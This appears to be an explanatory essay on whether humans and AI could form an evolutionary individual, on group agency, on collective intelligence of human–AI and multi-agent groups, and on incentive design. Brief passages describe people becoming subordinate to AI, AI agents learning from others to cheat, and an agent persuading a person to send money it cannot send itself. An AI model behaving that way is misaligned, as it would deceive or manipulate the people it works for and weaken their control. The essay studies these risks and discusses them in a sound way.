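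But rules from outside can be enough to start selection on wholes, as an experiment Rainey describes shows. Two strains of a bacterium differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, discarded the rest, and started two new wells from each chosen one, using about 100 cells for each new well. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest wells, both strains survived. The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate, and the researchers' rule alone made each well a unit of selection. Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold. In theory, the strains would eventually evolve ways to keep the mixture balanced without the scaffold, but this experiment was too short to show that.

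It matters less that people reproduce separately if the transition is egalitarian, like the origin of the complex cell. In such a transition both partners keep reproducing, but they must do so together. A person and an AI system could therefore meet this condition without anyone giving up having children, if each new person came with a descendant of a particular AI.

### Three routes for people and AI

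*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three ways people and machines might come to form an organism. "Autogenic" means that one partner arises inside the other's lineage, as AI arose among people. Some tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils also arose from within. They began as the cells of one animal and now spread from host to host, evolving as lineages of their own. These tumours still harm their hosts, so an internal origin does not guarantee a partnership.

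On the first route, AI persists without reproducing. Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg had centred a 2025 article on such a system. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening, where they imagine one global AI, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Today's large language models roughly fit this description. Developers retrain them, keep the improvements and release the next version, so the models change cumulatively without having offspring. They may also affect which people prosper, meet partners and have children.

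Rainey now holds that this falls short of a transition. Only people would still reproduce, and a child would inherit its parents' genes but no particular combination of person and AI. The AI would be part of the environment, like a climate, which can direct evolution for thousands of years by favouring some people over others without becoming part of anyone. Rainey allows one borderline case, in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a specific AI system. Even that would be only a small step towards a transition, because the combination itself would not reproduce.

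On the second route, AI systems copy themselves, vary, and evolve as separate lineages, and people form partnerships with them. This most resembles the origin of the complex cell, and it would bring the same conflict of interest between independent lineages. The partnership would therefore need policing, sanctions, or the freedom to choose another partner. Rainey also notes that engineers would still design these systems, which makes it unclear what would count as reproduction.

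On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Rainey's 2023 paper describes how this could work. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Each child would then inherit both its parents' genes and an assistant shaped by years with them. Person-assistant pairs would differ, some would have more children than others, and the children's pairs would resemble their parents'. This would not require putting AI into human cells. Families already pass on phones, apps and subscriptions, though loosely.

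The difficulty is that a human generation takes about 25 years, while suppliers replace AI systems far more often. If each year's updates preserved 90% of what made one family's assistant different from another's, only about 7% (0.9²⁵) would remain after one generation. A law could require families to keep old systems, but they would have strong reasons to evade it. Rainey wrote in 2023 that transitions in which people and machines form an organism were "imminently realizable". The later paper is more guarded, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that it sets out the conditions for recognising a transition but does not predict one.

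### Companies that copy themselves

Companies are the more worrying case because they are not limited by the slow human generation. Rainey discusses them briefly, and Schönfeldt develops the idea in a short theoretical paper, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, but calls the results preliminary. The two accounts are not independent, since Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures. Their argument has four premises.

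**AI could make a firm's routines much cheaper to copy.** Firms vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce, because it takes a lot of money and effort to train people and transplant an organisation. If a firm's procedures, knowledge and ways of deciding are stored in AI agents, it can copy the agents and hire new people for the remaining work. Restaurant chains have copied themselves without AI for decades, using manuals and training courses. What manuals leave out, such as the trust of local customers, is also hard to put into software.

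**The copies form descendant firms.** A new firm that starts with its parent's agents would resemble the parent and could later found firms of its own. This seems to be the weakest premise, because a company with a winning routine has little reason to create a competitor. It would rather run more copies itself and serve more customers, which is growth like the aspen's, not reproduction. Independent descendants are more likely to come from licensing, a planned break-up, or employees who leave with a copy. Cheap copying makes all of these easier, along with growth.

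**Competition selects among the firms.** Those that earn more found more descendants, and their traits spread. Plant and animal breeders use a simple formula for how fast this goes:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, *h*² is the share of that difference their offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in one generation. Suppose firms let their agents settle an average of 40% of decisions without asking a person, but the firms that start new firms average 60%. *S* is then 20 percentage points. If the new firms inherit 80% of that difference, they will average 56%, but if they inherit 10%, they will average only 42%.

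Inheritance among firms could well be that weak. Managers redesign what they start with and borrow from rivals. Nejad Kourki cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that human culture in general lacks clear lines of descent, because people learn from many others at once. Firms that rent the same model from one supplier would also start out more alike, and the supplier's next update would change them all together. A profitable practice can still spread, and may spread faster by imitation than it would by descent, but its spread does not make the firms organisms.

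**The people inside lose autonomy.** Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with routines and decisions that run through AI. The parts lost independence in every known transition, so a loss here would fit the pattern. But employees can resign, their children are not born into the firm, and hiring compliant people changes a firm's staff without changing human heredity. Complex organisation also does not always require more control. Nejad Kourki cites David Graeber and David Wengrow's account of early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, which functioned with less top-down control than later states. People could also lose influence to AI in ordinary companies that never produce a descendant, so such a loss would not by itself be evidence of a transition.

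### The mitochondrion

Rainey uses the origin of the complex cell to show how far one partner could become subordinate to the other. Two microbes joined, and one gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which the nucleus controls. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the partner who starts such a partnership will end up in charge. People made AI, but if selection ever acted on the two together, it would favour whichever arrangement reproduced best, and people might end up in the mitochondrion's position. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a future sketched by Rainey and Hochberg in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the hub for information.

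The comparison with mitochondria shows that a maker can lose control of what it makes, but not how likely that outcome is. The mitochondrion's ancestor became subordinate over a very long time, while it and its host reproduced together as one cell. No person and AI have yet reproduced as a unit for even one generation.

Hochberg is less worried. In the institute's statement he says that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more complex and stable forms of life emerged. Spencer's remark about feeling is a good reply. As far as anyone knows, mitochondria do not mind their lack of autonomy, but people would mind losing theirs, and the stability of the whole would do little to compensate them.

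### Wikipedia and a company of agents

Wikipedia is a hybrid collective that anyone can inspect. Volunteers write the articles and argue about the rules, while bots repair links, sort pages and undo vandalism. Volunteers can also reverse a bot's mistakes or block the bot. Wikipedia does well on functional integration because people and bots do different jobs and correct each other.

It does worse on the other tests. Editors cooperate extensively, but they also fight over articles and sometimes over the bots. Queller and Strassmann require much cooperation and little conflict of an organism, so they would class it as a society. It also fails Boomsma's conditions, because anyone can join and an editor can leave at any time and lose little.

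Wikipedia is unusually easy to copy, because anyone may reuse its text and software, but it has rarely reproduced. In 2002 a group of Spanish-speaking contributors, worried about advertising, took their articles and founded a separate encyclopedia, *Enciclopedia Libre*. This counts as reproduction because the new encyclopedia took both text and people from its parent. Most copies of Wikipedia have only the text, with no community to maintain it. A handful of offspring in more than twenty years is far too few for selection to work on. This history also poses a problem for the argument about companies, because copying Wikipedia has been almost free from the start and a population of descendants has still not appeared.

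A bookkeeping firm with four people and sixty AI agents could be very well integrated, with the agents reading invoices, reconciling accounts and drafting tax returns while the people deal with clients and sign the results. Even if all sixty agents are copies of one model, and so as alike as genetically identical cells, their likeness gives them no common stake in the firm. Cells in a body cooperate because each one's genes reach the next generation through the germ line they serve, whereas a supplier runs more copies of a model because customers pay for them. The agents are not committed to their roles either, since a new instruction can turn an invoice reader into a tax adviser. The firm also isn't closed, because the supplier can replace all sixty agents overnight.

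The firm might still come to think as a unit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats this as a separate question from whether selection acts on the firm as a unit, and either kind of unity could appear without the other. On Shi's scale, people and agents who share records and correct each other's errors are partially integrated. To reach the highest level, they would have to maintain and revise shared memories of events, and both draw on them across many tasks, in keeping with human goals. Shi finds that nobody has shown that any existing system does this.

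The bookkeeping firm is a tightly organised business but not an organism, mainly because it has no offspring. It would come closer if it regularly founded independent firms, if those firms kept their own versions of the agents through several rounds of founding, and if the differences between versions affected which firms went on to found more firms. All of this could be checked in company registers and software records before anyone decided whether to call the result an organism.

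## What groups of people and machines can do that their members cannot

A group can act as a unit without being an organism. The bookkeeping firm with four people and sixty AI agents has no offspring, but it could still conclude that a client's invoices are genuine even if no member has seen them all, aim to file every tax return on time, and act on both. Philosophers ask when such conclusions and aims belong to the group itself, while psychologists and computer scientists ask whether the group does better work than its members would alone. A group can have views of its own without doing better work, since a board of directors may hold a clear view for years and be wrong the whole time.

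### When a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known account of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A group agent is a group that itself meets these conditions, as firms, courts, universities and states can.

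Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike cooperate and share an intention, but List still regards each worker as the one who acts. Braess's drivers are even less like a group agent. They adjust to one another every morning, but nobody can explain the 80-minute drive by what the traffic as a whole believed or wanted. A group can still be an agent when its members disagree. The partners of a firm may quarrel for years about its direction while the firm bids for contracts and pays its debts.

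List's argument that group agents are real starts from the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same for states. If nobody can explain the behaviour without treating groups this way, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think the goals are real. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) examines whether groups really exist, and contrasts List's account with one that draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. A sceptic could reply that a full record of what every manager thought and did would explain the firm equally well, only at greater length. List and Pettit's stronger argument is that a group's judgments sometimes differ from those of most of its members.

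### The discursive dilemma

List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, takes the standard example from a 1986 article by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it, and not otherwise. The judges disagree about these two premises:

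| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict each other, because a court that says yes to both premises has to find the defendant liable. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. The defendant wins by two to one if the court votes only on the conclusion, but loses if it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, even though two of the three judges think that verdict is wrong.

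If opinions were random, three judges would produce the contradiction in the table about 9% of the time. Each judge can hold one of four combinations of views on the two premises, so three judges can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns, six of which lead to the contradiction. In a very large group, each premise would win a majority about half the time, so both would win about a quarter of the time. The conclusion would almost never win, because only about a quarter of the members would accept both premises, so about one case in four would produce a contradiction. Real opinions are not random, but the calculation shows that the problem is not limited to small courts.

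Other voting rules don't remove it. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe the dilemma as one instance of an impossibility theorem that they proved in 2002. It applies whenever a group must judge two separate propositions and a third that links them, such as "both are true" or "if the first is true, so is the second". No procedure can then satisfy all four of these demands:

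- It works for every combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- It always gives the group a consistent and complete set of judgments.
- It decides every proposition by the same rule, and looks only at what members think about that proposition.
- It gives every member equal weight.

Any workable procedure must give up at least one of these demands. Voting on the premises gives up the third, because the verdict on liability then depends on votes about other questions. Requiring unanimity gives up the second, because it leaves many questions undecided. Letting one judge decide everything gives up the fourth.

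The theorem matters most for groups that act over time. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has resolved to accept any client whose records are reliable and whose work it has time for. In March it decides that a new client's records are reliable, and in April that it has time for the work. In May, most members vote to turn the client away, some because they think the records are unreliable and others because they think the firm lacks the time. Following the May vote would contradict the firm's earlier decisions, but standing by those decisions would mean acting against what most members now think best. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes act against its members' majority view, which is why List and Pettit credit it with judgments of its own.

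The theorem does not require the voters to be human. If a program replaced Judge 3 and voted the same way, the court would face the same contradiction. Software could help by recording a group's decisions and flagging proposals that conflict with them. But whoever decides which questions count as premises, whether a person or a program, would gain real power, because the same three opinions can lead the court to either verdict depending on that choice.

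The dilemma shows that a group can hold a judgment that most of its members reject, but it gives no reason to think the group's judgment is better than theirs.

### Measuring collective intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. Collective intelligence here means a group's measured ability across many different tasks.

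Harvard Kennedy School's *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* describes two studies in which 699 people were randomly assigned to 192 groups. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did puzzles, brainstorming, negotiations and moral decisions. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and in the first study a single factor, called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its smartest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

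The finding became famous, but other researchers disputed it. In 2017 the psychologists Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the data and argued that the evidence did not establish a general factor. That same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies in which members' intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, which would mean that groups are clever mostly because their members are. Woolley, Kim and Malone defended the factor against Credé and Howardson in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Other experiments found no single factor in groups that communicated only by computer, so the idea may not apply to groups of people and software.

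Researchers have recently moved partly away from describing a group's collective intelligence with one number. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The best-fitting model was a hierarchy with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. A group might therefore remember well but reason badly. Woolley co-wrote both this analysis and the original study, so the analysis is not an independent check. All of this evidence comes from small groups that worked together for a few hours, so it tells us little about companies and even less about cities.

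Under a second measure, a group is collectively intelligent only if its result is better than any one member could achieve alone. The two measures can give different results, because a team might beat most other teams on every task and still do worse than its best member would alone. Someone deciding whether to set up a team usually needs the second measure, because the alternative is to give the work to one good person or one good model.

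### People and machines together

Machines can help a group of people solve a puzzle that no player can solve alone. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis assigned 4,000 people to 230 networks of 20 players and asked each player to pick one of three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and each group had five minutes. In most networks, three of the 20 players were bots, simple programs that picked whichever colour clashed with the fewest neighbours. Some bots always did this, while others chose at random 10% or 30% of the time.

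Bots that acted randomly 10% of the time helped most when placed at the best-connected points. The median group with these bots finished in 103 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for all-human groups. Bots that acted randomly 30% of the time did not bring the same benefit.

A smaller puzzle shows why a little randomness helps. Four players stand in a line, have only two colours, and show red, green, green, red. The two in the middle clash. If either switches, it clashes with its other neighbour instead, so neither gains by switching, and the players are stuck in an equilibrium, like Braess's drivers. If the second player turns red at random, the first player now has a clash and turns green. The line then shows green, red, green, red, and the puzzle is solved. In the experiment, people who weren't connected to a bot also solved their part of the network faster, since clearing one clash helps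 clear the next.

This was a game with a single right kind of answer and no conflict of interest. Most uses of AI look more like a person making a decision with a program's advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), compared combinations of people and AI with each working alone, using 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations beat people alone by a considerable 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever of the two was better alone.

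The average hides a pattern. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI by itself. Two of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bird species apart in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

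Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the program. The bird experts could tell which of its answers to reject, but the readers of hotel reviews could not and overruled correct ones. Combinations of people and programs did somewhat better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the effects came from creation tasks.

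Models have improved greatly since mid-2023, and AI now does many of these tasks better than most people. If the pattern holds, adding a person will lower the score more often than it did in these experiments. Even then, there may be good reasons other than accuracy to keep the person, such as the need for someone who can answer for the decision.

Larger mixed groups can avoid this trap if nobody has to decide whom to trust. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues took 2,133 written medical cases with known answers and combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with lists from five large language models. The doctors and models never conferred, and a program merged their lists by a fixed rule. Mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models or groups of models. Adding even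 one model to a group of doctors improved accuracy.

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors and models making different mistakes. As a simpler example, suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time and the group follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which makes 89.6%. If all three always fail on the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

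The diagnosis study is limited because it used written cases, with no patient to examine, and models that are now more than two years old. Newer models may leave doctors less to add, but the calculation would still apply. A weaker member improves a group only if its mistakes differ enough from the others' and the rule for combining answers gives it a suitable weight.

Copies of one model are therefore a poor way to build a committee. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls the result pseudo-diversity, a debate among agents whose errors are the same. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organising AI agents, and also ran real models on work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that imitated human organisations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, deliberation among agents with shared errors, or a burden of extra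 checking. Agents that worked from a shared record did better. Liu's condition for adding agents can be put as

gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking > costs of passing on context, computing and added risk

Information lost when one agent passes context to another is easy to overlook. In the bookkeeping firm, an agent that reads an invoice might report the total but omit a note that the client disputes half of it. The next agent would then treat the whole sum as owed. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they also see only the total.

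### Two million agents and forty-five

Two experiments from 2026 tested large groups of AI agents without people, and their results seem at first to conflict. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. It used the stricter measure, under which the group must beat its best member. The researchers' own agents, disguised as ordinary users, posted three kinds of task to see how the others would respond. The hardest were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. The next hardest were school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts scattered over several comments. The easiest task was to continue a count by adding the next number.

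| Task | Posts | Posts with a reply | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | The discussion reached the right answer on 3 |
| Arithmetic from scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were correct |

Answering the exam questions alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. The two-million-agent network got 0.14%, mainly because more than 98% of the questions received no comments. On the 35 questions with comments, the discussions got three right and the two models would have got five and seven, but this difference is too small to mean much. When Li and colleagues gave nine models the comments as background reading, with explicit answers removed, three did better, five did worse and one was unchanged.

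The arithmetic task is the most informative. Solving the problem required combining facts from several other comments. Agents attempted it in twelve comments, and eleven were right. So the agents could combine scattered information when they replied, but the network gave them no reason to. The result supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, since one counterexample is enough for that. It is weak evidence about what the same agents could do if given a common task.

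Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company had AI agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. A group of 45 agents received identical instructions, a forum for coordinating, and a request to review each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code independently. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

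These totals make the benefit of coordination look larger than it is. The group processed about four times as much text, 27 million tokens (fragments of words) against 6.5 million. It could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside that code. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find about as many flaws per token. A fairer comparison would also let the independent agents choose where to look. Still, the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the group did find flaws that the independent agents missed. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

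The two experiments' results are compatible. Anthropic's 45 agents had a shared task, a duty to answer, and a way to settle which answer was right, while Moltbook had vastly more agents but none of these. Finding flaws also suits a group, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Neither experiment kept the same agents and varied only how they were organized, so nobody yet knows how much each part of the arrangement contributed.

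### A society of agents

Some researchers expect such groups to be the main form that advanced AI takes. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people and many more AI agents in shifting combinations, where one person may direct many agents or one agent may serve many people. They call the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were also social. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

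Evans and colleagues also see the pattern inside single models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others reported that the written reasoning of models trained to reason contains something like a debate between perspectives, with questions and corrections, and that strengthening this debate made the answers more accurate. For the larger society, Evans and colleagues recommend AI systems that check other AI systems, and institutions whose roles stay the same whoever fills them, like those of judge and jury in a courtroom.

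Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) write more cautiously in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can together do more than any one model.

The cautious version fits the evidence fairly well. Anthropic's group divided up its work and found flaws that independent agents had missed, and mixed groups of doctors and models beat either kind alone. The recommendation to build institutions also looks sound, because the groups that did well had rules for combining or judging their members' work. Moltbook fits less well. Evans and colleagues cite it as an early glimpse of the future they describe, but Li and colleagues then found that a single model did far better there than the whole society. Defenders can correctly answer that Moltbook lacked institutions, but that also makes it a weak example of the future Evans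 and colleagues describe.

The claim that a single dominant mind is almost certainly the wrong picture goes well beyond this evidence, because none of these experiments compared a society of agents with a much stronger single model. The claim is also hard to test if a debate inside one model counts as a society, since a single giant model that reasoned this way would then confirm it too. The performance results give little reason to expect that the society will stay a mix of people and machines. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made performance worse, so competition might push people out of the groups that Evans and colleagues want them to help govern.

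### From the members to the group

In all of these cases, it would be a mistake to conclude that a group has a property because that property was built into one member. The court's majority contradicted itself even though each of the three judges was consistent, and the drivers in Braess's paradox all arrived late even though each took the quickest route.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, for example when hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups built on the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models only 17–36% of the time. The agents could reason well enough from the facts, but in most groups the decisive facts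 had too little influence on the discussion.

The rule applies to safety as well as skill. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that aligned agents, meaning agents that each act in accordance with human values, do not necessarily form an aligned collective. Their essay relies more on reasoning than on data, but Anthropic similarly concludes from its experiments that coordination does not follow from individual agents' intelligence or alignment. An agent that is honest by itself may also learn from others to cheat.

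Members' faults don't automatically carry over to the group either. The bots that helped their groups most in Shirado and Christakis's experiment made one choice in ten at random, so individually they played slightly worse than bots that always avoided clashes. Testing the bots one at a time would have favored the ones that helped less.

Showing that a group has some property requires either testing the group in the arrangement in which it will work or explaining how the property survives the members' interactions. Sometimes the explanation is short. If none of the bookkeeping firm's sixty agents has permission to send money, they can't send any, however much they discuss it among themselves. The firm as a whole still can, because its four people have that permission and an agent might persuade one of them to use it.

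## Incentives for the people in the system

People at the bookkeeping firm sign tax returns that its AI agents have drafted. A signature looks the same whether someone studied the return for an hour or glanced at it, so the owner cannot pay for care directly. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal, here the owner, wants work done, and the agent, in the sense of someone who works on another's behalf, decides how hard to try. The usual result is moral hazard, which *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes as people working less hard on someone else's project than on their own.

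The owner doesn't know everything an employee knows. An employee knows roughly how many returns she can check properly in a day, but if the owner asks her for that number and will make her answer her daily target, she has a reason to name a low one.

So the owner has to pay for signals of good work, such as the number of returns finished or the errors that turn up later. Suppose that checking a batch of returns carefully costs an employee $20 in time and trouble. A later audit finds no mistakes in 90% of the batches she checks carefully and in 50% of those she skims. The owner pays a base amount, plus a bonus for each batch that passes. A workable scheme then has to meet three conditions:

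- **Incentive compatibility:** people do best for themselves by doing what the designer wants, whether that is working carefully or reporting truthfully. Care raises the chance of a bonus by 40 percentage points and costs $20, so the bonus must be at least $50 (0.4 × 50 = 20).
- **Willingness to take part:** people do at least as well under the scheme as they would elsewhere. If the employee could earn $60 in the same time at another job, she needs a base of $35, because 35 + 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 60.
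- **Budget balance:** the payments never exceed the money available. The owner pays at most $85 a batch, which is affordable if the client pays $100.

A poor signal makes it hard to meet all three at once. If skimmed batches passed the audit 80% of the time, care would raise the chance of a bonus by only 10 percentage points, and the bonus would have to be $200. The owner would then pay an average of $180 a batch in bonuses, while the client pays only $100. Charging the employee $100 up front for each batch would bring the owner's average net payment back to $80, but few people would take a job in which they lost $100 whenever a batch failed, so the owner would do better to improve the audit.

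### Common schemes and their side effects

Scekic, Truong and Dustdar (2013), in *Incentives and Rewarding in Social Computing*, break every incentive scheme into three parts. An evaluation method measures or judges what someone did. A condition determines when the result has consequences. A rewarding action is the consequence, which may be money, a new position, or information such as a ranking. In the bookkeeping firm, these are the audit, a pass, and the bonus. Conditions can be far more specific, as in their example that selects the people under a particular manager who scored above 60% in at least ten months of the past year.

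The same bonus can have different effects depending on how work is evaluated. Counting finished returns is easy and consistent, but people neglect whatever the count leaves out. A manager can judge the whole job, but managers tend to rate everyone near the average and avoid giving low marks, and some employees put their effort into pleasing the manager. Votes by colleagues reduce the influence of one manager's bias, but voters in a large group can't follow everyone's work, so they favour people who already have a good reputation.

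The main schemes that Scekic and colleagues describe each have a known side effect:

| Scheme | How it works | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per performance | Pay rises with measured output | People neglect unmeasured work and help one another less |
| Quotas and bonuses | People who reach a threshold get a one-off payment | Effort drops after an evaluation if the next one is far off |
| Relative evaluation | People compete against one another, as in a contest | Beginners lose heart, and solidarity falls |
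| Promotion | Winners get a higher position | Rivals have less reason to help one another |
| Team pay | Members share a reward for the group's result | Weak members hide in the group, and the best earn too little |
| Psychological incentives | Praise, rankings, badges or fear of dismissal | The best and worst workers hardly respond |

Pay per performance has raised productivity by 25–40% on simple, repetitive tasks, in ordinary companies and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. But other studies attribute about 30–50% of such gains to the better workers this kind of pay attracts and keeps. An employer who introduces performance pay without changing staff should therefore expect a smaller gain.

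Team pay can discourage worthwhile effort because each member gets only a share of what their extra work adds. Suppose ten people split a bonus equally, and an extra hour from any of them would add $50 to it. Whoever works the hour would need $20 to make up for the effort. The team as a whole would gain $30 after accounting for that effort, but that person would get only $5, so nobody works the extra hour. Adding some individual pay reduces the problem, and Scekic and colleagues cite evidence that the mixture works better than team pay alone.

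In the first half of 2012, Scekic and colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 internet companies and organisations that described themselves with terms such as "crowdsourcing", and examined the 140 that used incentives. Of these, 59 (42%) ran contests and 46 (33%) paid people for small tasks. Only three used team pay. About 7% offered any kind of promotion, although it is the most common incentive in traditional companies. The researchers attribute this to short working relationships, since people who join for a single task don't stay long enough to be promoted.

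Few of the companies combined several schemes, but Locationary, an online business directory, did. Contributors earned lottery tickets for each entry they added or corrected, which rewarded quantity, and a share of the entry's revenue, which rewarded choosing valuable businesses. Trusted members voted on every entry to protect accuracy, and the company paid out only after a delay, to people whose standing was still good. These examples date from a decade before chatbots could do much of the paid work.

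### The balloon contest

An employer who pays by any of these schemes usually knows who the workers are, but teams in a 2009 contest had to reach people who might happen to see a weather balloon, without knowing who they were. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, placed ten red balloons around the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. An intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods.

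A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, explain how. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. It promised $2,000 to the finder, $1,000 to the person who recruited the finder, $500 to the person who recruited that recruiter, and so on, halving the payment at each step. The first payment uses half of the $4,000, and each later payment uses half of what remains. For a chain of *r* people, the total is therefore

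2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + … = 4,000 × (1 − 1/2ʳ)

A chain of three costs $3,500 and a chain of ten costs $3,996. No chain, however long, can reach $4,000.

An ordinary referral bonus gives people a reason to tell friends who might see a balloon. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) points out that the MIT scheme also gave them a reason to tell friends who would probably only pass the message on.

But every recruit is also a competitor for the $2,000. Pickard and colleagues illustrate this with a small case. Three people know about the contest. Two of them, whom we can call Ana and Ben, each have one friend who hasn't heard of it. Someone who knows about the contest is sure to find the balloon, and each of them is equally likely to be the one. The expected payments are:

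| Who recruits a friend | People searching | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | $667 | $667 |
| Only Ana | 4 | $750 | $500 |
| Both | 5 | $600 | $600 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gains by recruiting, and the same is true of Ben. So both recruit, and each expects less than if neither had. Their situation is much like that of the drivers with Braess's link, except that here the designer wants this outcome, because five people search better than three. Pickard and colleagues prove that recruiting everyone you know is also an equilibrium in larger networks, provided that nobody controls access to more than half of the network.

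The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours before the contest began, and found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes. The largest tree of recruits contained 602 people and the deepest had 14 levels. The result shows that such a scheme can mobilise strangers very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the payments were the reason, because one team ran the scheme once and nobody tried the same campaign with different payments.

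### False recruiters

Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that people could cheat. A finder could sign up under a false name, use that name to recruit himself, and then report the balloon. He would collect $2,000 as the finder and $1,000 as his own recruiter, for a total of $3,000. A second false name would raise the total to $3,500, and more names would bring it ever closer to $4,000. Some of the money would come from honest people, because a single false name would cut the genuine recruiter's payment from $1,000 to $500.

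Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The MIT team found no successful case in its data, perhaps because the contest ended before anyone thought of trying it. Permanent referral rewards give people much longer to work it out. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) lists Groupon and Dropbox among the companies that have used such rewards.

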